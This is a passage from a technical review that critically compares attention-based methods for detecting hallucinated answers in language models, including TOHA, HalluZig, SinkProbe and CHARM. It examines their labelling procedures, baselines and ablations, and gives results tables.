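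An experiment with unfinished programs suggests the same conclusion. CodeTD predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.633 from only the first 100 tokens of DeepSeek-Coder's BigCodeBench solutions, compared with 0.69 from the complete programs. Some of this may come from early mistakes in the code, but the difficulty of the task is already clear by then.

Having a detector choose between solutions to the same problem is a better test of whether it responds to the program itself. Voronkova and colleagues had CodeTD pick the program it scored as most likely to be correct, out of 25 for each HumanEval problem and 5 for each MBPP problem. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the chosen program passed.

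| Model | HumanEval, random choice | HumanEval, CodeTD's choice | MBPP, random choice | MBPP, CodeTD's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 28.6 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 26.0 | 39.7 | 35.2 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 39.1 | 56.7 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.8 | 64.0 | 52.6 | 62.0 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 72.5 | 74.3 | 61.4 | 64.8 |

The gains range from 1.8 to 17.6 percentage points. Knowing that a problem is hard doesn't help with choosing a program, so CodeTD must also detect something about the individual programs. This is the paper's most convincing result and the closest to practical use. However, the only comparison is with a random choice. Picking the program with the highest log-probability, or the one that LapEigvals rates best, might give similar gains, and the team could easily have tried both with the data it already had.

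The same doubt applies to the question-answering results, because LapEigvals, the curvature features and HalluZig all use attention maps that include the question, so a probe could learn to recognise obscure questions. None of the three papers reports how well the question alone predicts an error. Comparing right and wrong answers sampled for the same question would show how much of the AUROC remains when difficulty is held constant.

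### Wrong answers and grounding

None of these experiments measures grounding directly. When a quiz question has no passage, attention to the prompt goes to the question, the worked examples and the opening marker, none of which contains the answer. The AUROC of 0.889 on TriviaQA therefore gives no reason to expect LapEigvals to detect details in a summary that are missing from the source.

Coding tasks come closer to testing groundedness than question answering does, because a program that ignored part of its specification would be ungrounded in much the same sense as a summary that its source doesn't support. But test results don't distinguish these programs from ones with logical errors. Testing whether attention features respond to ignored requirements in particular would require labels that identify which requirement a program missed, or answers that people have checked against a supplied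 text.

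## Experiments on answers unsupported by a supplied text

Bazarova and colleagues built the detector TOHA for answers that a model writes from a supplied text. TOHA scores each answer by averaging MTop-Div, a measure of how weakly the response tokens are tied to the prompt, over a few attention heads. The experiments with TOHA come closer to testing groundedness than quiz questions or coding tasks do, because the source is in the prompt.

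### How TOHA chooses its heads

TOHA needs a small set of answers with known labels. The main experiments use 100. The algorithm has five steps:

1. For every head and every labelled answer, compute MTop-Div and divide it by the number of response tokens.
2. For every head, subtract the average for grounded answers from the average for hallucinated ones.
3. Rank the heads by this gap, with the largest first.
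4. Score the labelled answers with the top head alone, then with the average of the top two, and so on up to ten. Keep the number of heads that gives the highest AUROC.
5. Score each new answer by averaging its MTop-Div per token over the chosen heads.

If a head averages 0.62 on hallucinated answers and 0.50 on grounded ones, its gap is 0.12. If the averages are reversed, the gap is −0.12 and the head ranks near the bottom, although it separates the two groups just as well. TOHA therefore does not use heads in which a low score indicates a hallucination, whereas a logistic regression would. The gap also does not account for how much a head's scores vary between answers.

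Choosing from about a thousand heads with only 100 labelled answers risks picking heads that look good by chance. If the heads were useless and unrelated to each other, the best of a thousand would still have an AUROC of about 0.69 on a balanced set of 100 answers. Averaging several heads reduces the effect of one bad choice. Bazarova and colleagues report that performance stays mostly stable with 50 labelled answers instead of 100, and that a single head does well.

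### How the test answers got their labels

The experiments use five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the datasets come from RAGTruth, which human annotators labelled. In MS MARCO, the model answers a question at some length from retrieved passages, and in CNN/DM it summarises a news article. RAGTruth has no responses from Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, so the tests on these two datasets cover only the other three models.

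The team generated and labelled answers for three more datasets. SQuAD has questions about a passage, CoQA has conversations about a passage, and XSum has news articles to summarise very briefly. For XSum, the team used only GPT-4o to label whether a summary contained a hallucination. For SQuAD and CoQA, it first compared each answer with the reference answers and labelled exact matches as grounded. Answers that contained none of the references and had little word overlap with them (a ROUGE-L score of at most 0.3) were candidate hallucinations, which GPT-4o then had to confirm.

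As described, this procedure gives no label to the answers in between. The SQuAD prompt asks for a brief but complete sentence, while the reference answers are short excerpts from the passage, so a correct full sentence containing the excerpt counts as neither an exact match nor a hallucination. The remaining grounded answers are copied word for word from the passage. A detector can do well on such a set by recognising verbatim copying, or perhaps just very short answers. Bazarova and colleagues don't test a length-only baseline.

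The filtering also seems to have left mostly clear cases. Three team members labelled about 100 answers from each dataset, and the team kept those on which all three agreed. GPT-4o matched these labels about 81% of the time on CoQA and 85% on SQuAD, averaged over five versions of its instructions. If 15% of the labels in each class were wrong at random, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.85. TOHA reaches 0.96 on SQuAD with Mistral-7B, so the final labels there must be more than 85% accurate, or their errors must coincide with TOHA's.

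The team also kept the numbers of hallucinated and grounded answers fairly close, such as 776 of each for Mistral-7B on CoQA. The least balanced set, XSum for Qwen2.5-7B, has 194 hallucinated summaries and 556 grounded ones. Balance alone doesn't affect AUROC, but removing doubtful answers does.

### TOHA's results

The table gives TOHA's AUROC, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Model | SQuAD | CoQA | MS MARCO | XSum | CNN/DM |
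|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.84 | – | 0.65 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.79 | – | 0.69 | – |

The worst result on short questions is better than the best result on summaries. On the two datasets with human labels, the six scores average 0.63. The CNN/DM score for Mistral-7B has a standard deviation of 0.09 across the splits, so some splits must have scored close to chance.

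HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, falls in between. On this dataset, TOHA scored 0.80 with Llama-2-13B, 0.10 above the next-best method, and 0.71 with Mistral-7B, where two other methods scored 0.70.

TOHA performs worse on very short answers than these averages suggest. When Bazarova and colleagues separated one-word SQuAD answers from longer ones, AUROC was lower on the one-word answers, though still better than guessing. This is a serious limitation for a method that does best on short questions. The drop makes sense because MTop-Div leaves out the step in which the model chooses a one-token answer.

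SelfCheckGPT, which relies on extra sampled answers, is the strongest competing method. In the main comparison, it uses only one extra answer, to keep its computation closer to TOHA's. In the appendix, it uses 20, and the difference between the two methods is much smaller. TOHA scores higher in 13 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, scores lower in seven, and ties in one.

SelfCheckGPT with 20 extra answers outperforms TOHA on summaries, with an average score of 0.66 against 0.63. With Llama-3.1-8B, it also scores higher on CoQA (0.95 to 0.84) and XSum (0.75 to 0.65). TOHA has a large lead on SQuAD with most models. Bazarova and colleagues report that TOHA's advantage over every rival is statistically significant, with p = 0.0016 for SelfCheckGPT. That value is consistent with a comparison against the one-answer version. The same kind of test on the published 20-answer scores gives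 a p-value of about 0.13, which is weak evidence of any difference.

Speed is a better argument for TOHA. It was seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT when SelfCheckGPT generated a single extra answer, and Bazarova and colleagues estimate that it would be more than 70 times faster with the 10 to 20 answers SelfCheckGPT normally uses. However, a system can only benefit from this if it can read its attention maps. Many systems use FlashAttention, which computes attention in small blocks and never stores the whole map. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes modified code that extracts some attention statistics during this calculation, but other statistics require a second pass.

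### An ablation that may measure length

Bazarova and colleagues tested whether links within the prompt are mostly noise by replacing MTop-Div with the length of the minimum spanning tree of the whole graph, including the prompt. The published table seems to have its two models swapped, since the MTop-Div scores under Mistral-7B match those of Llama-2-7B in the main results, and vice versa. The table below corrects this.

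| Model | Dataset | Whole-graph tree | MTop-Div |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | CoQA | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | MS MARCO | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | CoQA | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | MS MARCO | 0.37 | 0.76 |

MTop-Div is clearly better in all four cases, but the scores of 0.37 and 0.38 are odd. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the tree's length carries information, but that hallucinated answers tend to get the lower scores. If links within the prompt only added noise, the AUROC should fall towards 0.5. For Llama-2-7B on MS MARCO, reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.62, close to MTop-Div's 0.65.

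Response length could explain this. If the team kept step 1 of the algorithm, it divided the length of a tree spanning hundreds of prompt tokens by the number of response tokens, so longer responses would get lower scores in every head. Longer responses also have more room for a hallucination, which would push the AUROC below 0.5. The ablation would then show that the length of the prompt's tree shouldn't be divided by the response length, but would show little about whether the prompt's links are noise.

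### HalluZig and the effect of mixing tasks

RAGTruth has a third task besides questions and summaries, in which the model describes a business from structured data such as its opening hours. Models hallucinate much more often in this task. In the official test set, annotators found hallucinations in 579 of the 900 business descriptions, compared with 160 of the 900 answers and 204 of the 900 summaries. If a test mixes the three tasks, a detector could therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.72 just by giving every business description one score and every other response a lower one.

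This effect may have raised TOHA's scores on the whole of RAGTruth. With Llama-2-7B, its AUROC was 0.70 on the full dataset, 0.65 on MS MARCO alone and 0.56 on CNN/DM alone. With Llama-2-13B, the scores were 0.80, 0.67 and 0.56. Bazarova and colleagues give no separate score for business descriptions, so the higher overall scores could also come from good performance on that task.

Samaga and colleagues tested HalluZig, their zigzag-persistence detector, on RAGTruth summaries generated by Llama-2-7B. The attention maps came from Llama-2-7B in one test, and from a different model run on the finished text in the other two. The AUROCs are below.

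| Model supplying the attention maps | AttentionScore | Persistence images | Betti curve | Persistence entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Persistence entropy is barely better than guessing, although Samaga and colleagues describe all three ways of summarising the barcode as competitive. Persistence images, the best version, score 0.13 to 0.19 higher than AttentionScore. As on the FAVA passages, these results are the best of several training runs, whereas AttentionScore is an untrained measure. The paper gives no averages over runs for RAGTruth. When false alarms are limited to 5% of sound responses, persistence images detect 18% to 26% of hallucinated ones.

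A bigger doubt is whether the test set contained only summaries. The published percentages for Llama-2-7B are consistent with a set of 450 responses, 226 of them hallucinated. Samaga and colleagues say they used the official test split, but that split has only 204 hallucinated summaries from all six models. Across all three tasks, it has 450 responses from each model, so the experiment may have included answers and business descriptions as well as summaries. If so, HalluZig could have reached much of its 0.73 by telling the tasks apart. That should be easy for a feature that depends on text length, because business descriptions average 199 tokens and the other responses about 140. Scoring the summaries separately would show whether this happened.

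HalluZig did about as well with attention maps from another model reading the text as with maps from Llama-2-7B, the model that wrote it. A reader's attention maps can't record what happened inside the writer, so the detector must be using something visible in the finished text and its source. This makes the approach useful for checking the output of closed models. *FlashAttention with Statistics* also uses separate reading models, all small, and finds that adding attention features significantly improves detection in six of twelve combinations of dataset and reader. But we can learn little about why the writer hallucinated from features that work equally well on a reader's maps.

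### Finding the unsupported words

Several detectors score individual tokens or short spans, because a warning about a whole summary doesn't show the reader where the error is. Lookback Lens and *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) both do this with labels from GPT-4o. The simplest version of *AggTruth* adds up each head's attention on the source passage, excluding the instructions and the question, and averages the result over windows of eight tokens. With Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.723 on questions and 0.706 on summaries when trained on a different dataset for the same task. A retrained Lookback Lens scored 0.752 and 0.700, so excluding the rest of the prompt brought no clear benefit in these tests.

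Human annotators marked the exact hallucinated words in RAGTruth, which makes it a better test. In *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a token's attention to the source as a signal, with one value for each source token in order. They use a Fourier transform to split this signal into slow and fast variations, discard the slow ones, and measure the size of what remains. Each head provides one such number for attention to the source and another for the response so far, and a logistic regression combines them. The table compares this method's token-level AUROC with that of the lookback ratio.

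| Model | Task | Lookback ratio | Fast variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Questions | 0.848 | 0.858 |
| Llama-2-7B | Business descriptions | 0.844 | 0.860 |
| Llama-2-7B | Summaries | 0.716 | 0.743 |
| Llama-2-13B | Questions | 0.873 | 0.879 |
| Llama-2-13B | Business descriptions | 0.877 | 0.883 |
| Llama-2-13B | Summaries | 0.670 | 0.736 |
| Mistral-7B | Questions | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| Mistral-7B | Business descriptions | 0.885 | 0.886 |
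| Mistral-7B | Summaries | 0.795 | 0.804 |

The new feature is usually a little better, with its largest gains on summaries. A high value can come from precise copying as well as from scattered attention, so the measure doesn't quite support Qi and colleagues' interpretation. They interpret fast variation as a sign of fragmented, unstable attention, which they associate with hallucination. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the one source word it is copying. A single spike contains all frequencies equally, so keeping the faster half leaves a size of 0.9 × √0.5, or about 0.64. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the source scores zero. The classifier therefore has to learn from the labels what a high value means in each head.

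Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, get useful results without looking at attention to the source at all. They take only the part of each attention map in which response tokens attend to each other. For every token and head they compute three numbers:

- the average attention the token receives from later tokens and itself, which is its sink score with a correction for position
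- how evenly that attention is spread over the tokens it comes from
- how evenly the token spreads its own attention

These numbers stay matched to their tokens, unlike the sorted eigenvalues in LapEigvals. Ogasa and Arase pass them to a small transformer, followed by a layer that takes neighbouring labels into account. The attention maps come from Llama-3-8B, which wrote none of the responses. The table shows token-level F1 scores in percent.

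| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, plain attention weights | 56.3 | 55.3 | 42.7 |
| Three features, weights scaled by vector length | 55.6 | 55.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to mark hallucinations | 59.7 | 50.4 | 41.6 |
| Lookback Lens, windows of eight tokens | 20.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Correcting for the length of the value vectors, as in the second row, makes little difference. Both versions do about as well as a language model fine-tuned for the task, slightly worse on questions and slightly better elsewhere. On summaries, the corrected version finds 39.5% of the hallucinated tokens, and 51% of the tokens it flags are hallucinated.

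The detector succeeded on a summary that listed two weekends of free entry to American national parks when the article mentioned only one. It marked all the dates. It missed an error in another summary, which called Doug Ducey the governor of Texas, although the article described a law he had signed for Arizonans.

Lookback Lens's zero F1 score mostly reflects how the experiment turned scores into decisions. Fewer than 3% of the tokens in the test summaries are hallucinated, so a plain logistic regression makes the fewest errors by labelling every token as not hallucinated, which makes F1 zero. Qi and colleagues found that the same lookback ratios rank summary tokens with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80. A lower threshold for flagging tokens would have produced a higher F1.

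Two other detectors account for indirect support from the source. When a model copies a long name from the source, the later parts of the name may depend mainly on the parts it has just written. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) estimate how strongly the retrieved documents influence each token, including influence that passes through earlier response tokens. They use the model's internal representations more broadly and report substantial gains on two benchmarks. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) trains a neural network to pass information along the edges of the attention graph, so it can learn indirect routes from examples.

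### Why summaries are harder

Part of the gap between TOHA's results on short questions and on summaries must come from the labels. On SQuAD, and to some extent on CoQA, TOHA has to separate answers that exactly match a reference from answers that share almost nothing with one. The task may also contribute, because a good summary rephrases its source, so its tokens may not link strongly to any one source word even when every statement is supported. The experiments include no unfiltered dataset of short answers with human labels, so the effect of the labels can't be separated from that of the task.

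Bazarova and colleagues offer another explanation, that a long response contains only a few hallucinated tokens. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that hallucinated passages in RAGTruth have a median length of five tokens, while responses average about 129 tokens. If each hallucinated token raised MTop-Div by 0.2, five of them would raise the average of a 129-token response by less than 0.01, but would raise the average of an entirely hallucinated five-token answer by 0.2. Ordinary variation between responses can easily hide the smaller change.

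This dilution also differs between the two RAGTruth datasets that TOHA uses, although their responses are nearly the same length and were labeled in the same project. Ogasa and Arase's counts for the test set give an average of about 39 hallucinated tokens per hallucinated answer to a question and about 17 per hallucinated summary. This fits TOHA's higher scores on MS MARCO (questions) than on CNN/DM (summaries).

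But dilution can't be the whole explanation. Qi and colleagues score each token separately, without averaging over the response, and their AUROC is still 0.11 to 0.14 lower on summaries than on questions. TOHA's gap between MS MARCO and CNN/DM is about as large, at 0.09 to 0.16.

The kind of error may matter more. Contradictions of the source make up about 8% of the hallucinated tokens in answers to questions and 35% in summaries, and the rest are unsupported additions. Using plain attention weights, Ogasa and Arase's detector found 74% of the added tokens in answers but only 4% of the clearly contradictory ones. In summaries, it found 47% of the tokens in obvious additions and 16% in obvious contradictions. A possible explanation is that contradictions often reuse words from the source, as the wrong weeks for the ultrasound scan did in the earlier example.

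Business descriptions don't fit this pattern. About half of their hallucinated tokens are contradictions, and the detector found 65% of the obvious ones, a larger share than it found of the additions. Their sources are the longest of the three, so source length doesn't explain why summaries are hard. One possible reason is that the listings all have the same fields and models tend to misread the same ones, for example by taking an empty field to mean "no". A trained classifier could learn where those mistakes usually occur without checking the source. News articles have no fixed layout, so a detector has fewer such regularities to rely on.

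## Comparisons with simpler measures

A new detector usually differs from the one it beats in more than its features. It may also have a better classifier, more labelled answers or cleaner labels, and any of these can account for a gain of several points. To measure what the features contribute, a comparison must use the same answers, labels and classifier for every method.

### One classifier for every feature

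The 2026 paper on attention sinks by Binkowski and colleagues makes the broadest comparison of this kind. It introduces a detector called SinkProbe, which computes every token's sink score in each head and keeps the k largest. A logistic regression then makes its prediction from these scores across all heads. For the small map from the first section, with k = 2, the input would be 0.7 and 0.27.

The SinkProbe experiments used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets. Five datasets contain general questions and were also used in the LapEigvals experiments. The other two, GSM8K and UMWP, contain math word problems. GPT-4.1 compared the models' answers with reference answers, except on GSM8K, where a program checked them. The labels therefore mark whether an answer was wrong, not whether it was ungrounded. The models probably answered SQuADv2 questions without the passages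 here too, since they got 76% to 82% of them wrong.

Every trained method used the same logistic regression. The team split each dataset into five parts, using the same split for all methods, and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. The table shows AUROCs averaged over all 28 combinations of model and dataset.

| Input | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Largest sink scores (SinkProbe) | 0.82 |
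| Lookback ratios | 0.81 |
| MTop-Div | 0.81 |
| Largest Laplacian eigenvalues (LapEigvals) | 0.80 |
| Log-determinants | 0.79 |
| Largest self-attention weights | 0.79 |
| AttentionScore (untrained) | 0.70 |

SinkProbe comes first in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the averages are very close. The lookback ratio, which is older than the graph methods and uses no graph, does as well as MTop-Div and slightly better than LapEigvals. Log-determinants, which depend only on the diagonal of the attention map, are about three points behind the best method. Training a probe on them, instead of adding them up as AttentionScore does, improves the result by nine points, while the best and worst of the six trained inputs differ by less than four.

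For Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the four models, the differences are small compared with the spread across the five test sets (the figure after each ± is the standard deviation).

| Dataset | Lookback ratios | MTop-Div | LapEigvals | Sink scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.841 ± 0.063 | 0.813 ± 0.062 | 0.804 ± 0.049 | 0.811 ± 0.036 |
| HaluEval | 0.837 ± 0.009 | 0.837 ± 0.009 | 0.831 ± 0.009 | 0.849 ± 0.008 |
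| NQ-Open | 0.782 ± 0.022 | 0.776 ± 0.025 | 0.765 ± 0.028 | 0.787 ± 0.026 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.783 ± 0.014 | 0.770 ± 0.012 | 0.777 ± 0.019 | 0.790 ± 0.011 |
| TriviaQA | 0.866 ± 0.009 | 0.865 ± 0.007 | 0.860 ± 0.003 | 0.878 ± 0.008 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.804 ± 0.039 | 0.811 ± 0.030 | 0.806 ± 0.042 | 0.821 ± 0.052 |
| UMWP | 0.866 ± 0.017 | 0.841 ± 0.005 | 0.847 ± 0.007 | 0.876 ± 0.011 |

Across all four models, SinkProbe's typical lead over the next-best method is about one point, and in roughly two thirds of its wins the lead is smaller than the standard deviation of SinkProbe's score. A lead this small can still be consistent, because all methods share the same test sets and a difficult set lowers every score together. The lead is steadiest on HaluEval and TriviaQA, which have the most answers. On GSM8K, Mistral-Nemo gave only 153 wrong answers, about 30 per test set, so the ranking there is unreliable.

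Binkowski and colleagues tried nine values of k for SinkProbe, from 1 to 100, and reported the best result for each combination. They did the same for LapEigvals and the self-attention weights, but the lookback ratio and MTop-Div have no such setting to tune, which gave SinkProbe an advantage over them. On TruthfulQA, the best k for SinkProbe was 2 with Phi-3.5 and 100 with Llama-3.1-8B, which looks more like noise than a property of the models. Picking the best of nine noisy results could produce a good part of a one-point lead.

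The largest differences are on UMWP, and their direction depends on the model. SinkProbe leads by 0.041 with Llama-3.1-8B but trails the log-determinants with Llama-3.2-3B, 0.757 to 0.809. UMWP mixes ordinary problems with unanswerable ones, so a probe could score higher there by recognising unanswerable questions, regardless of the model's answer. The features that help with this may differ from those that help on quiz questions.

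### Do the older measures depend on sinks?

Binkowski and colleagues explain the similar results by arguing that the earlier methods all implicitly rely on attention sinks. The argument is strongest for LapEigvals, because each eigenvalue equals a token's sink score minus the token's self-attention weight.

Although the identity holds for every token, the two detectors can select different tokens, because SinkProbe keeps those with the highest sink scores and LapEigvals keeps those with the largest eigenvalues. In the small map with k = 2, SinkProbe keeps tokens 1 and 2, while LapEigvals keeps tokens 4 and 3 (eigenvalues 0 and −0.05). SinkProbe nearly always keeps the opening marker, which LapEigvals tends to drop.

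The paper acknowledges that no such formula exists for the lookback ratio. The two measures are linked because each row of an attention map sums to 1, so attention on a sink leaves less for everything else. A sink in the response draws attention to the response, while one in the prompt draws it to the prompt without making the model use the prompt's content. But the two measures can also change independently. If token 4 of the small map gave 0.4 to each prompt token instead of 0.7 and 0.1, every lookback ratio would stay the same, but the sink score of token 1 would fall from 0.7 to 0.625 and that of token 2 would rise from 0.27 to 0.37.

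According to the paper, a sink has short distances to other tokens and so tends to appear in the spanning tree used to compute MTop-Div. If a head has a dominant sink and every response token gives at least half its attention to the opening marker, the spanning forest attaches each response token directly to the marker. MTop-Div per response token is then 1 minus the average attention that response tokens give the marker. In the small map, tokens 3 and 4 give token 1 an average of 0.6, so MTop-Div per response token is 0.4. The marker's sink score averages the same weights together with those from the prompt, so in such heads the two features carry nearly the same information. In a head without a dominant sink, MTop-Div depends on each token's own strongest links, which sink scores don't measure.

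Two detectors can have similar AUROCs and still catch different answers, so similar scores don't prove a common signal. A more direct test would be to train a probe on sink scores and lookback ratios together. If both reflect the same thing, the combination should do no better than either one alone. Binkowski and colleagues did not try this, but they found that a probe forced to use few inputs could do about as well with 1% to 4% of the sink scores as with all of them. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the probe kept 38 out of 6,720. The sink scores are therefore highly redundant, which makes it less surprising that different summaries of the same attention maps give similar results.

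### Topology on answers with a source

Bazarova and colleagues found that topology had a much larger advantage when a model answered from a supplied text. They trained a classifier on MTop-Div from all heads and compared it with classifiers trained on other summaries of the same attention maps.

| Input to the classifier | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B, CoQA |
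|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTop-Div | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Distance between prompt and response barcodes | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Entropy | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary barcode and graph features | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Sparsity | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Attention to the first token | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

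On CoQA, the lead over the next-best feature is more than 0.2 for both models. On MS MARCO, which has human labels, it is 0.09 for Mistral-7B and only 0.02 for Llama-2-7B. The paper gives no standard deviations. Entropy scores only 0.38, and because a trained classifier should do no worse than guessing (0.5) on new answers, a score this low suggests a small test set or an unstable classifier.

The comparison also does not show why MTop-Div performs better. MTop-Div is the only feature in the table that measures how strongly the response is linked to the prompt. The distance between barcodes also uses the boundary between prompt and response, but it compares the separate shapes of the two parts and ignores the links between them. MTop-Div's advantage might therefore come from measuring those links, which the lookback ratio also does, rather than from the spanning forest.

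Answer length could also explain the scores of 0.96 and 0.98. Raw MTop-Div is a sum over response tokens, so in a head where a token typically contributes 0.5, a three-token answer scores about 1.5 and a twenty-token answer about 10. TOHA divides the sum by the number of tokens, but the description of this experiment doesn't mention the division. If the experiment used raw sums, the classifier could do very well on CoQA by recognising short answers, because the labelling kept grounded answers only if they exactly matched a short reference.

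A separate experiment in the appendix compares MTop-Div with the lookback ratio directly. The team put the ratio through TOHA's own head-selection procedure.

| Model | Dataset | Lookback ratio | MTop-Div |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | CoQA | 0.76 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B | XSum | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CoQA | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XSum | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.69 ± 0.03 |

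MTop-Div leads the lookback ratio by 0.08 to 0.14, whereas the two features performed equally well in the SinkProbe comparison. Part of the difference probably comes from the procedure, which only uses heads where hallucinated answers score higher. That suits MTop-Div, but the lookback ratio should be lower for hallucinated answers. Unless the team reversed the ratio, which the paper doesn't specify, the procedure would skip the heads where the ratio works as intended. Even with the ratio reversed, the procedure would skip heads where the original ratio is higher for hallucinated answers, and those heads also helped Lookback Lens.

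TOHA also uses much less labelled data than the probes in the SinkProbe comparison. It chooses its heads with 100 labelled answers, while the probes trained on more than 7,000 for TriviaQA. When there are few labels, a feature has to work well in individual heads. A classifier trained on thousands of labels can find a useful combination of almost any reasonable set of head-level features, which would make the methods' results more similar.

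The difference in task may be the main reason the results disagree. A quiz question comes with no source, so MTop-Div, which measures links to the prompt, has little to detect and no reason to do better than other measures. The results for attention to the first token also fit this explanation. This feature is among the weakest in TOHA's comparison, at 0.61 to 0.65, but Binkowski and colleagues describe the top sink, which is usually the first token, as a strong signal by itself on questions and math problems. Still, neither paper trained probes on sink scores, lookback ratios and MTop-Div for the same human-labelled answers with a source text, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement is due to the task.

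### A hidden-state probe with 100 labels

Activation vectors are easier to store than attention maps, so attention features are worth using only if they outperform a hidden-state probe or improve its results when combined with it.

Bazarova and colleagues compared TOHA with a linear probe on Llama-2-13B, giving each method 100 labelled answers. TOHA scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.27 on CoQA (0.92 versus 0.65), 0.10 on SQuAD, 0.08 on XSum, 0.05 on MS MARCO and 0.01 on CNN/DM.

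This comparison is a fair test of what each method can do with 100 labels, but not of how much information the activations contain. An activation vector in Llama-2-13B has 5,120 numbers, so a probe trained on 100 examples has far more coefficients than examples and can fit the examples perfectly without learning anything general. TOHA only selects a few heads, and the direction of the effect it looks for is set in advance. With the one to two thousand labels that Chuang and colleagues recommend for a trained probe, the linear probe would probably improve a good deal, while TOHA would gain little.

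The paper doesn't describe the probe's input, so it isn't certain that the probe uses activation vectors. On all five datasets, the probe's AUROC is within 0.02 of that of another baseline, which scores an answer by the model's uncertainty about its next token. This may be a coincidence, or the probe's input may be some form of the same uncertainty.

### A neural network on the attention graph

*Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* provides a better comparison with hidden-state probes, which are trained on the full training data. Its own detector, CHARM, is a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph. CHARM learns from labels what to compute from the attention map, instead of summarising it with a formula.

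In CHARM's graph, each token is a node that starts with a list of its self-attention weights in all heads. In one version the list also includes the token's activation vector from one layer. Two tokens share an edge if the attention between them exceeds 0.05 in at least one head, and the edge carries the weights from all heads, with those of 0.05 or less set to zero. The network then updates the tokens as follows:

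1. For each edge from a token to an earlier one, a small neural network produces a message. Its inputs are the earlier token's list, the weights on the edge, and a mark that records whether the earlier token belongs to the prompt or the response.
2. The token averages the messages it receives.
3. A second small network combines this average with the token's own list to produce a new list.

CHARM repeats these steps up to three times, and each round lets information travel one edge further. A final classifier scores each token separately, or averages the tokens' lists to score the whole response.

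The paper proves that a network of this kind can approximate two older measures, the lookback ratio and AttentionScore, to any precision. For the lookback ratio, the messages store attention to the prompt and attention to the response in separate slots. Adding up the messages gives the total attention and number of tokens for each part, and the second network does the division. For AttentionScore, the network ignores the edges, takes the logarithm of each self-attention weight and averages the results. The proof relies on the fact that small neural networks can approximate these operations as closely as needed, provided that the texts have a maximum length and the weights stay above a fixed positive minimum.

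This result is narrower than the paper's claim that CHARM subsumes earlier attention-based heuristics. The proofs don't cover LapEigvals or MTop-Div, and the argument doesn't extend to sink scores in any obvious way. CHARM's messages travel only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token receives no information about how much attention later tokens give it. The proof also uses a version of CHARM that adds the messages and keeps every edge, whereas the tested version averages them and removes edges with attention weights below a threshold. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 words of the source, each weight is 0.01, and the threshold removes all of those edges. Even if a network can represent a measure, training may not find it.

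The experiments cover both kinds of hallucination. NQ consists of answers to questions and CNN of news summaries, all of which Chuang and colleagues generated with Llama-2-7B. GPT-4o marked the words in them that the source doesn't support, and the detectors score individual tokens. On the other three datasets, the detectors score whole answers from Mistral-7B as right or wrong. The questions in Movies are about films, those in WinoBias are about whom a pronoun refers to, and those in Math are word problems. The table gives AUROCs.

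| Detector | NQ | CNN | Movies | WinoBias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden-state probe of three layers | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.781 |
| Lookback Lens, tuned | 0.719 | 0.744 | – | – | – |
| LapEigvals | – | – | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| Self-attention averaged over linked tokens | 0.660 | 0.701 | 0.786 | 0.638 | 0.774 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
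| CHARM, attention and activations | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

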